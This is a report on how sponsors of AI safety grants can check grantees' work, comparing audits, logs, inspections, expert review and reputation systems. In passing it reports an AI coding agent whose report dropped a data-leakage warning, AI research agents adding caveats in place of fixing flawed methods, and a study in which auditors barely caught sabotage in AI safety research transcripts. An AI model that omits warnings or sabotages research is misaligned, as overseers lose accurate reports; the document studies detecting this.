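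Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any mistake in them. Replication avoids this because a second team studies the same question with new data. The team could write its own true and false statements and fit its own probes to the same three models. If the word "not" appeared equally often in the true and false statements, a probe that had only learned to detect negation would fall to about 50% accuracy.

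Replication is expensive because the second team has to redo much of the work. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an attempt to implement 255 published papers without looking at the authors' code. Few sponsors could pay to replicate all the work they fund, but a sponsor could afford to replicate the main result of a few important grants.

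The outcome can also be hard to interpret. The second team may fail to reproduce the finding because of bad luck or a small difference in method. If it succeeds, the sponsor has good evidence that the finding is true but can't be sure the first team did the work, because an expert could have invented scores that turned out to be roughly right.

### What an expert reader adds

Kirgis and colleagues report a case of research that was poor despite an excellent work record. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave them to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and rented computers for experiments. The original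 researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken machines and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented an experiment, so an inspector would have been satisfied that the work was done.

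The experts rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen pointed out that one agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "a huge leap". David Africa objected that the other agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Signatures, timestamps and sealed processors can't produce criticisms like these, because making them requires knowing what would count as a good answer to the question.

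AI reviewers flagged many of the same problems. The agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But it listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A different AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter reviewers had recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

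The experts weren't neutral either, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also too few to show how often experts get such judgements right. But the experts gave specific reasons, which another specialist can check against the paper much more easily than a bare score or a conference's rejection.

The sponsor of the probe grant could commission reviews like these without waiting for a conference. Two specialists working two days each would cost $4,800 at $150 an hour. They wouldn't have to rank the paper against thousands of others, which would remove one cause of the disagreement at NeurIPS. The sponsor could ask them separately whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the result bears on models that mislead their users.

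The sponsor should also give reviewers the original plan, the dataset, the code and the logs. A reviewer who suspects that the probe detects the word "not" can then use the dataset and the saved scores to compare, within minutes, how the probe did on statements with and without that word.

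## Track records, references and reputation systems

Expert reviews of the probe paper would cost $4,800 and cover one project. Sponsors often rely instead on what they and their contacts already know about the applicants, which is cheaper. A reputation helps a sponsor predict who will do the work, and it gives grantees something to lose if they don't. A grantee can have a good record without having much to lose, or the reverse. A distinguished researcher about to retire has an excellent record but no future grants to lose, while a student with no record may have a forty-year career at stake.

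### When the threat of losing future grants works

Suppose a grantee gains *g* by taking the money and not doing the work. Let *q* be the chance that the sponsor finds out, and *V* the value of the future funding the grantee would then lose. Cheating brings in *g* and costs *qV* on average, so the threat deters a grantee who cares only about money if

*qV* ≥ *g*.

If the probe team could keep $200,000 by doing nothing, and would lose $1 million in later grants if discovered, the chance of discovery, *q*, must be at least 20% for the expected loss to match or exceed the gain.

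*V* shrinks if funders don't talk to each other. If half of that $1 million would come from funders who never hear about the probe grant, the team has only $500,000 to lose and *q* must be 40%. If *V* is less than $200,000, even certain discovery isn't enough.

A reputation system doesn't by itself raise *q*, the chance of catching a grantee who did nothing, but it means the sponsor doesn't have to check every grantee. The sponsor could reach a *q* of 20% by inspecting one grant in four at random, provided each inspection has an 80% chance of exposing such a grantee and grantees don't know in advance which grants the sponsor will inspect.

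The prospect of future funding gives a sponsor little assurance when a grant is the grantee's last. A doctoral student with an industry job waiting, or an organisation that plans to close, may have almost no future funding to lose. The sponsor then has to rely on the grantee's honesty or on its own ability to withhold money it hasn't paid yet.

### Starting again under a new name

A grantee can also escape a bad record by taking on a new identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a game between strangers on the internet. Two players each earn 1 if both cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 and leaves the partner with −1. If both cheat, they earn nothing.

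When names are permanent, other players can punish a cheat in the next round, so everyone does better by cooperating. But a cheat who can easily change names can return as a newcomer. The established players can prevent this by treating every newcomer badly for a round. A returning cheat then gets −1 where an honest player would get 1. Cheating gains the player 1 but starting again loses 2, so the cheat ends up worse off, as long as players usually stay for another round.

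Honest newcomers get the same treatment. Friedman and Resnick prove that, if players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than this one. They consider an entry fee, which would let people trust newcomers but exclude some who can't afford it. They also propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym in each community without revealing who they are.

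Most grantees apply under their legal names and can't easily change them, but a team whose last project went badly can register a new non-profit. A sponsor should therefore keep records on the researchers as well as the organisation. Some people in AI safety do use pseudonyms, including Qualy the Lightbulb, a past Manifund regrantor (someone Manifund gives a budget to make grants).

### What a good record is worth

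The clearest measurement of the value of a reputation comes from an experiment selling vintage postcards. For *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an eBay dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer made up pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities. He gave the same service under every name.

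Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller. His lots sold 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the new sellers' lots. The estimate of the premium is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero.

A premium of that size is weak protection against cheating. A seller who took $10 and never posted the cards would lose about 81 cents on each later sale of the same size, so the lost premium would exceed the $10 only after at least 13 such sales. Few research teams will ever apply for 13 more grants, so paying a little less to people with bad records won't deter much cheating, and a funder has to be willing to stop funding them.

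Resnick and colleagues also report evidence that past conduct predicts future conduct. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.50% for those with exactly one earlier blemish. Yet buyers in a second, smaller experiment paid new sellers with one or two negative ratings about as much as those with none. The negative comments were vague and came from accounts with no history, so buyers may have had good reason to ignore them.

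Kaltman and colleagues (2014) examined 1,492 heart, lung and blood research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers with more publications and citations before the grant also produced more highly cited work with it. The reviewers' ranking of the funded proposals didn't predict citations. These results support funding people with good records, but citations partly measure how well known a researcher already is. Sempere also noted, in a much smaller review of AI safety grants, that experienced grantees did better.

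### Buying a record

Sponsors who judge applicants by publication and citation counts are relying on numbers that people can fake. In 2010, the computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented a researcher called Ike Antkare and gave him about a hundred nonsense papers that cited each other. Labbé generated them with SCIgen, a program that MIT computer scientists had built to expose conferences that accept papers without reading them. Google Scholar soon listed 94 of Antkare's papers with at least 94 citations each, which gave him an h-index of 94, higher than Einstein's.

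Antkare was a demonstration, but other people used SCIgen to submit fraudulent papers to conferences, and publishers have retracted 122 of those papers. People also sell citations directly. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), at New York University Abu Dhabi, created a profile for an imaginary scientist and bought 50 citations for $300.

Paper mills sell authorship of ready-made papers. In 2023, the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, largely because of signs that people had manipulated its peer review. A person could therefore buy a publication list that looks respectable to someone who only counts the entries.

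Bought citations help an applicant much less if the sponsor reads two of their papers and asks the applicant how they did the work. AI safety funders are probably harder to fool this way than a large ministry, because they seem to rely more on what people they know think of the applicant.

### References and regranting

Manifund's regranting programme is designed to use that kind of personal knowledge. It gives experts budgets and lets each make grants alone, which Manifund argues makes them directly responsible for the grants' quality. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by June 2026, an average of about $15,000 per grant.

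The regrantors publish their reasons, so outsiders can see how much depends on personal recommendations. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might coordinate without communicating. He wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and all were positive. Joel Becker paid for three months of Sean Peters's research and later gave $150,000 to Peters's new group in Sydney, Lyptus Research. Becker said that colleagues had very heavily influenced his opinion and that his original judgement of Peters had held up. He could also look at the results of the first grant before giving more.

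A reference can contain information that no application would. Richardson writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that Evan Hubinger mentored Jesse Hoogland before becoming the main funder of Hoogland's project in 2023. Four regrantors gave the project a total of $143,200, and it grew into Timaeus. Hubinger had watched Hoogland work, which is better evidence of how someone will behave on a grant than a list of their papers.

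A mentor also wants a former student to succeed, and may find it hard to report that the project went badly. Richardson discusses a case with even closer ties, in which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his regranting budget on the center's own platform for writing about AI. Richardson thinks this was a reasonable use of money but a poor fit for the programme, since a donor who wanted to support the center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputes the choice of example and points to an earlier grant that had more time to show results.

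Richardson's review covers three grants that Manifund particularly liked and three that seemed less suited to regranting. It is useful because funders seldom publish doubts about their own grants. But Richardson calls his views low-confidence, and Manifund stresses that it isn't calling the latter three grants bad. The review doesn't establish how often regrantors' grantees do what they promised.

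Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post, lists only successes. One is a $7,200 grant for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Manifund argues that a few big successes can justify a whole programme of risky grants. That may be right for a donor who cares about total impact, but a sponsor checking whether the other grantees did the work needs a list that includes them.

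The post also treats later funding as evidence that an early grant was good, but later funders may have relied on the earlier ones. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how the regrantors' published reasons for supporting Timaeus were helpful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders. If four funders support a team because they all trust the same mentor, their support gives a fifth funder only one independent endorsement.

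People may also keep their doubts to themselves. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which eBay buyers gave sellers a negative rating only 1% of the time. eBay's founder once urged users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them. Friedman and Resnick suggest that users feared getting negative ratings in return. A researcher who is asked about a colleague has more to fear, because the colleague may review the researcher's next paper or sit on the panel for their next grant. A sponsor will probably learn more by asking the researcher what they saw ("Did you see the logs?") than whether the applicant is good.

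Standing on forums such as LessWrong is another kind of reputation. Richardson notes that a 2024 review of AI safety research, which Manifund helped to fund, got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition. He considers this slightly disappointing but would still have supported the grant. The new edition was similarly thorough, so a sponsor who judged it by upvotes would have underrated it.

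### A small circle of grantmakers

Critics complain that AI safety grantmakers are few, closely connected and mostly self-taught. One critic, who ran a policy group that several AI safety funders had turned down, looked up the staff of five major funders in 2025. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement, which provides much of the field's funding. He argued that the grantmakers had learned the job from each other and couldn't easily learn from results, because it may take decades to find out whether a grant made AI safer. He wanted funders to score applications against published criteria, as he had done when he helped award grants for homelessness services.

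In reply to the critic, one grantmaker doubted that any well-functioning fund has formal criteria. Another had concluded that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate that funders mostly have to make their best guess. A third worried that applicants would chase whatever the criteria measured, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score if it explains why.

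The critic had an obvious stake in the argument, but he seems right that written criteria would make favouritism easier to notice. They would be especially useful for judging whether past grantees delivered. A grantmaker may need intuition to decide whether a research idea is promising, but not to record that a team promised 200 runs and logged 140.

Manifund addresses the problem of a small circle by adding more grantmakers. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows about different opportunities. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* also proposes giving larger budgets to people who "made good calls in the past", which would give regrantors a reason to protect their own reputations.

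The proposed list shows how hard it is to find people outside the existing network. It includes founders whom Manifund funded early on, such as Hoogland, and it discloses that one former regrantor is married to Manifund's Austin Chen. Manifund admits that it could use more people with different networks. Asking for recommendations doesn't necessarily help. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes a regrantor's attempts to find new people this way. One recommender suggested somebody whom that recommender had already funded.

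### The MIT paper on AI and materials research

Members of a well-connected circle can also be wrong about someone they know personally. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. He reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials and that the best of them gained most. David Autor, a leading labour economist, said he was "floored". Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called the paper fantastic.

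Toner-Rodgers had a good record. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that he had written a paper with one of his college professors and worked for two years at the New York Fed, where he helped with research that nobody has challenged. He had also got into a doctoral programme that admits about 40 of its 800 applicants.

Toner-Rodgers had pitched the idea to Autor, and Acemoglu attended his first talk about it in June 2024, but neither endorser had seen the experiment, which supposedly took place inside a company. Neither has said publicly whether he saw the raw data. The department has since discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers, which suggests that it didn't do so routinely.

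Earlier drafts contained warning signs. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from over three-quarters to 57%. Autor declined to say whether he had seen the April draft, but called the questions legitimate.

The problem came to light through a stranger, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs. He thought the AI tool sounded too good to have existed at its supposed date. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu, who began to investigate and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee the next month.

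Meanwhile, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controls such an address can send emails that seem to come from the company.

In May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper's withdrawal but kept the outcome of its investigation confidential, so it has not publicly found that Toner-Rodgers made up the data. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. 3M and Corning told the Wall Street Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor given him data.

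*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, calls the work entirely fraudulent and lists further clues. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of real workplaces. The paper also gave metals, polymers and other materials a single novelty score, which the blogger thought made little sense. The blogger expected peer reviewers at an economics journal would have missed these problems because they would not have known enough about materials.

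A sponsor could have avoided this by asking Toner-Rodgers for the company's name in confidence, finding its phone number independently, and calling someone in charge of research to ask whether the trial had happened. An email from an address that the grantee supplied would not have been enough.

The case also makes the threat of a ruined reputation look like a less reliable deterrent. The student had a promising career to lose. If he did invent the study, he either thought he was unlikely to be caught or didn't consider the risk. Elkan saw the paper only after it had become famous, and few papers get that much attention. Retraction Watch's *Princeton student says she did not conduct the experiments* (2026) describes an engineering paper that stayed in a journal for about two years before its author retracted it. She says she never ran the experiments it described and that the results were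 calculations for a proposed study.

### Newcomers and people whose projects fail

If sponsors respond to such cases by funding only people they already trust, newcomers will miss out on funding because of somebody else's dishonesty. A small first grant is a fairer way to limit the risk. If a newcomer could gain only $20,000 by cheating and hopes for $1 million in later grants, a 2% chance of discovery is enough to deter them. The sponsor should say at the start that good work can lead to a larger grant, because a newcomer who doesn't expect more funding has none to lose by cheating.

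Honest researchers whose projects fail face a different danger, which is that a sponsor will mistake bad luck for idleness. Let *m* be the chance that this happens to a grantee who did the work. That grantee also expects to lose some future funding, so cheating costs only (*q* − *m*)*V* more than working, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *m*)*V* ≥ *g*.

With the probe team's figures and *m* = 10%, the chance of catching a cheat has to rise from 20% to 30%. So punishing honest people, besides being unfair, weakens the threat because they gain less from being honest.

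A sponsor who never again funds a team whose project failed would deter cheating, but would also push honest teams towards projects that are unlikely to fail, as Gross and Bergstrom warn.

Sponsors can reduce this problem by recording whether the team did the promised work separately from whether the project succeeded. The entry for a failed probe study might read "200 runs completed and checked; probes no better than chance". An entry like this should help the team's next application. The team should be able to see the entry and reply to it, as eBay sellers can with buyers' feedback.

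This kind of record also helps people who don't know a well-known researcher who could give them a reference. They can keep timestamped logs and let an inspector choose which runs to repeat. Checking 22 runs costs about $1,650, so the sponsor can afford to do it before deciding whether to trust them with a larger grant.

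## The methods compared on one grant

A sponsor can't afford to use every method on every grant, so it needs to know which problems each one would find. Suppose the probe team sends in its paper in December, reporting that its probes identify false statements with 97% accuracy. The team might have invented the report, altered the numbers, picked one lucky run from many or made an honest mistake. It might also have done good work that the sponsor had no reason to pay for.

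### Five ways the grant could fail

If the team did nothing and invented the report, an inspector would probably find out within an hour, because there would be no saved activations on which to refit a probe and the cloud account would be nearly empty. An accountant might notice that invoices for $84,000 of computing were missing, though the salary payments would look normal. If the sponsor had required an observer program, the team would have no signed record to show. Timestamped logs would be much weaker evidence, because a patient team could invent them week by week. Reviewers who read only the paper would have little chance of noticing. Good references wouldn't expose the team either, as the MIT study of AI and materials showed.

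Now suppose the runs took place, but the lead researcher changed the best probe's score from 61% to 97%. The chance of catching the change depends on where the researcher made it. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, prepared 74 small scientific calculations, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report, and then made a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the documents contradicted each other. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in every document. A simple checking program that traced every reported number to its source found all 49 contradictions and none of the 25 consistent errors.

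An AI model that read the same files objected to 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually after working out the right answer from the code. It also objected to 12 of the 74 correct versions, though eight of those objections identified real mistakes Dong had made in preparing those versions. The calculations were short enough to do by hand. Nobody can work out a probe's accuracy that way, so the sponsor would need someone to refit the probe.

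If the researcher changed only the paper, comparing it with the timestamped logs would show that the 97% figure had been altered. If the researcher changed the log before hashing it, the sponsor would need a repeated run or an observer's record to detect the change. A financial audit and an ordinary peer review would not reveal the change in either case.

Reporting only the best of many runs is harder to catch, because the reported number comes from a real run. If the team tries 20 useless settings on the same 100 test statements, each would score 50% on average, but the best would typically score about 59%. Repeating that run gives 59% again, and an enclave would certify it. The plan from the first day, an observer's count of the runs and the cloud bill all help, but they can miss runs on a private machine. A reviewer can still catch the problem by testing the winning probe on 100 new statements,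 where its score should fall back to around 50%.

Reviewers who have the logs can still miss a problem in them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a system of AI research agents, describes a test in which three AI auditors checked the work of a separate coding agent. The coding agent's report had dropped a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to calculate its final score. All three auditors missed this because the evidence, though present in the files, was scattered across separate experiments. The probe team should therefore hand over an index with one line for each run, as well as the 200 log files.

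An honest but unsound study, such as one whose probe detects the word "not", passes every check on the records. Catching it takes a specialist with access to the dataset, and AI tools give uneven help. Dong also planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific data. An AI auditor and a program with rules written from the tables' documentation together flagged 112 of them. The auditor caught some tables with mixed units that the program had missed, but it caught none of the 20 with duplicated rows or the 20 with a shuffled column of answers. Those faults show up only when someone compares many rows. The same is true of the pattern in the use of "not", since each statement looks fine by itself. A few lines of code that count words in the true and false statements would reveal the pattern, but someone has to think of writing them.

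Flaws planted on purpose are even harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people with full records of AI safety experiments barely beat chance at spotting sabotage.

Finally, the work could be sound but paid for already. If a student did all the runs two years ago on another sponsor's money, repeating the runs or having experts review the work would not reveal this. The cloud bill might, because this year's would include little of the computing needed to produce the activations. An accountant could find one salary charged to two grants, but only by examining the whole organisation's accounts rather than this grant's alone. The easiest check is to ask the team for a list of its other grants and contact those funders. This is one of the few problems that funders can catch directly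 by talking to each other.

Work that has nothing to do with safety also passes every check on the records, and conference reviewers may admire it. Only someone who understands the sponsor's worry can object that the work doesn't address it. They should do so before the award, by asking what the team's result could change about how people supervise AI models. A sponsor who approved a study of geography statements can't fairly complain in December that the study isn't about safety.

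### The methods against the six claims

In the table below, "supports" means a good result is strong evidence for the claim. "Partly" means the evidence is weak or incomplete, and "does not" means there is little or none.

| Method | Spending | Activity | Origin of results | Authorship and date | Soundness | Relevance to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | Partly | Partly | Does not | Partly | Does not | Partly |
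| Financial audit | Supports | Partly | Does not | Partly | Does not | Does not |
| Inspection with repeated runs | Partly | Supports | Supports | Partly | Does not | Does not |
| Signed and timestamped logs | Does not | Partly | Partly | Partly | Does not | Does not |
| Observer program or enclave | Does not | Supports | Supports | Partly | Does not | Does not |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Does not | Partly | Supports | Does not | Does not | Does not |
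| Rerunning the published code | Does not | Partly | Partly | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Peer review of the paper alone | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not | Partly | Partly |
| Expert review with the work record | Does not | Partly | Partly | Does not | Supports | Supports |
| Track record and references | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not |

Some of these marks are debatable. A progress report gets "partly" for four claims because some people who would neglect the work wouldn't lie about it in writing. A financial audit partly supports the claim about activity because it confirms that the team paid people and rented computers, but not what the team did. An inspection partly supports the claim about spending because the cloud bill covers only computing.

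Timestamped logs partly support the origin of results because they reveal later changes but not a false first entry. An observer program is rated "supports" for activity, although a determined team could deceive it. A zero-knowledge proof is rated only "partly" for activity because the computation could be years old. The rating for rerunning code is based on Keita and Homan's point that a successful rerun shows the code can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper.

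Conference reviewers judge whether a paper matters to their field, which only partly shows whether it matters to the sponsor. The sponsor can also ask specialists directly. They may still disagree about relevance, but their reasons are the best evidence available. An expert who reads the logs may also notice signs of invention or selective reporting, which is why activity and origin are marked "partly".

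The row for track records may seem harsh, but a good record isn't evidence of what happened during this grant. (A colleague who watched the runs is a witness, and a signed statement from them would be an attestation.)

No method fully proves who did the work and when. A signature identifies a key and a cloud bill identifies an account, but other people or AI agents may have used either. A university's statement of employment, the agents' session records and a private conversation with each researcher would together come fairly close to proving it.

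### What a warning is worth

Most grants probably have no serious flaw, and this makes warnings less reliable than they look. Suppose that 5 of 100 grants are seriously flawed. If a check catches a share *d* of the flawed grants and wrongly flags a share *a* of the sound ones, and *p* is the share of all grants that are flawed, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor whose rates can be applied here. With logs and code, *d* was 78.3% and *a* was 30.0%, so the auditor would flag about 4 of the 5 flawed grants and 28 or 29 of the 95 sound ones. Roughly one flag in eight would be right. With papers alone, *d* was 47.0% and *a* was 44.3%, so it would flag 2 or 3 flawed grants and about 42 sound ones, and one flag in nineteen would be right. Picking grants at random would do almost as well, since one in twenty is flawed.

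These rates come from AI-written projects, and each test checked for only one kind of flaw. A sponsor who checked every grant for all four kinds would flag about 77% of the sound grants, if the false alarms were independent.

The sponsor should therefore investigate flagged grants rather than cancel them automatically. Cancelling them all would punish 28 or 29 sound teams to stop 4 flawed ones, and honest teams would have less to gain from doing the work. Inquiries are affordable by comparison. Two hours of an expert's time on each flagged grant, at $150 an hour, would cost about $9,700 in total, or roughly $2,500 for each flawed grant among them.

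A mismatch between a paper and its log deserves more weight. Dong's tracing program raised no false alarms on 74 correct reports, although with so few reports the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. The sponsor can also show the team both numbers and ask which is right.

### Cost, delay, privacy and burden

A financial check on a grant of this size is inexpensive. The Union of European Federalists paid €2,420, including tax, for the certificate on its €315,000 of costs, or about 0.8%. The accountant signed it in May of the following year. Such certificates don't cover lump sums or flat rates, according to the Slovenian government's *The Certificate on Financial Statements (CFS) in Horizon Europe* (2024), so a sponsor who pays a fixed price for each milestone would do better to pay for an inspection.

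The table compares the main options for the probe grant. The working times are rough estimates, and the expert fees assume $150 an hour.

| Method | Cost | Wait for a result | What outsiders see | Work for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly one-page report | Time to read it | None | A summary | Two days a year |
| Financial certificate | About €2,400 | Months | Payslips and bank statements | Finding the documents |
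| Inspection of 22 runs | $1,650 | Days | Code, logs and cloud account | Giving access and a day of calls |
| Hashes and timestamps | Almost nothing | None | Hashes, until someone checks the files | Minutes a week |
| Observer program | Little | None | Hashes, until the team shares the report | A prefix on each command |
| Enclave for every run | Up to $25,000 | None | The signed results | Adapting the code |
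| Two specialist reviewers | $4,800 | One or two weeks | Paper, dataset, code and logs | Answering questions |
| Conference review | Nothing | About four months | The paper | Submission and replies |

The methods that reveal the most about the research also require the team to disclose the most to outsiders. A confidentiality agreement is usually enough protection when the models are public, as they are for this grant.

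A check can also save more than it costs. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 608 villages that had received public money for projects, mostly roads. In some villages, chosen at random, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending that had gone missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. Each audit cost $500, almost 6% of the roughly $8,800 a typical village received, but after all costs the village was still $245 better off on average.

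AI safety grants probably lose much less to theft than these roads did, so checking them would probably bring a lower return. Checks that cost 3% of each grant pay for themselves if they keep about one grant in 33 from being completely wasted.

### Paying for what can be counted

Checks can also make research worse if people neglect whatever nobody checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

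In a simple version of their model, a researcher spends *t*₁ hours on work that the sponsor can measure, such as logged runs, and *t*₂ hours on work that it can't, such as thinking about the dataset. The effort costs the researcher *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends only on the total hours. Leaving out measurement error, the sponsor pays

*w* = β + α*t*₁,

where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each measured hour. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, but it earns α on the runs and nothing on the dataset. If α is above zero, a researcher who cares only about pay and effort will spend every hour on runs. If α is zero, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the sponsor wishes.

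Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Under that assumption, if the research is worthless without the unmeasured task, the sponsor does best to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure the runs perfectly. A sponsor who paid the probe team $1,000 for each logged run would reward it for starting run 150 when it should have been checking the dataset for the word "not". Basing future grants on the number of runs would have the same effect.

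One proposed remedy is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An engineer could be responsible for the logged runs while a researcher on a fixed salary built the dataset. The result also depends on whether the tasks compete for the same hours. Keeping good logs takes some time away from thinking, but it makes mistakes easier to find, so a modest logging requirement may well improve the research.

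Real audits have shifted behaviour in this way. J-PAL reports that village elites in Indonesia responded to audits by hiring more of their relatives, which auditors found harder to detect than missing materials. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits in Chile made public bodies less likely to buy through auctions. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many infractions. An inspector who asks about every logged run could likewise lead research teams to log fewer runs. The sponsor should fix the number of questions for each grant, however long the log is.

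People often reply that random checks prevent this kind of gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, only the worker knows which of two tasks is easier, and is tempted to concentrate on that one. A cautious worker who doesn't know which task will earn the higher reward puts effort into both. The sponsor of the probe grant could draw lots in December to decide whether to examine the dataset, code, logs or write-up.

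In the model, uncertainty exposes the worker to more risk, which a small team may find hard to bear. The draw also has to include work that only an expert can judge, or the team can still safely neglect it. The check has to be likely enough to change the team's behavior. The Indonesian villages where 27.7% of spending went missing already faced a 4% chance of an audit.

Another reply is to make the goals flexible, so that researchers can drop a target that no longer makes sense. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two groups of leading biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded one group for five years at a time and let its members change direction. The other group had standard US government grants, with shorter terms and defined projects. The institute's researchers produced 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but also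 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before.

The study can't rule out that the institute picked researchers who were about to do well anyway. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite. The institute also still checked results. Its first review was lenient, but the second depended much more on performance.

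ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, lets its staff change projects while they are running. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff often did so, especially by changing timelines, and that they reacted more to poor performance than to good. This suggests that a funder can manage flexible goals if it has enough knowledgeable staff.

Random checks therefore seem a reasonable answer to the multitask problem, provided they cover much of the work and are fairly likely to happen. The main argument for flexible goals is that they encourage bold research, and neither study tested whether they reduce gaming. They also give a team an excuse to redefine success after seeing its results, so the probe team should timestamp every change of plan, with its reason, before running the new experiments.

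### Combinations for three sizes of grant

The following combinations are suggestions, reasoned from the evidence on each method, and no sponsor has tested them as packages.

For a $20,000 stipend, the sponsor could ask for a one-page report at the end, with links to the researcher's output, and hold a half-hour call. The sponsor should ask about other funding but needn't examine how the researcher spent the money, since a stipend is for living on. If the work involves experiments, the sponsor could inspect one stipend in ten at random. At $1,650 each, inspections would average $165 per stipend, or 0.8% of its value. If an inspection catches an idle researcher 80% of the time, such a researcher has an 8% chance of being caught overall, which should be enough to deter someone who hopes for much larger grants later.

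The probe grant is worth checking every time. On the first day, the team would send its hashed plan and the sponsor would reply with a random number for choosing the test statements. The team would then timestamp its logs weekly, send a page each quarter and use an observer program for its main results. In December, an inspector would choose 22 runs from the complete list, add any others that support a headline figure, and compare the log with the cloud bill. Two specialists would review the paper with the dataset and logs, and test the best probe on new statements. All this, plus a financial certificate, would cost roughly 3% of the grant. The sponsor could hold back the last $30,000 until the checks are finished, but should promise to finish them within a month so that the team isn't left without money.

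A sponsor that spent the same 3% on checks would have $150,000 for a $5 million programme of twenty projects. Specialist reviews of all twenty would cost $96,000, and inspections of five chosen at random about $8,000. That would leave about $46,000 for an accountant and for repeating one important result with new data. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are worth the trouble only for projects that test a secret model.

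A programme of this size can also lighten the checks on grantees who do well. The EU already audits organisations it rates as low-risk less often or less thoroughly. But according to slides by Argoudelis, a consultant on EU grants, one condition is participation in at least 150 earlier projects, which rules out almost everyone except large institutions. For AI safety teams, two clean inspections would be a fairer requirement.
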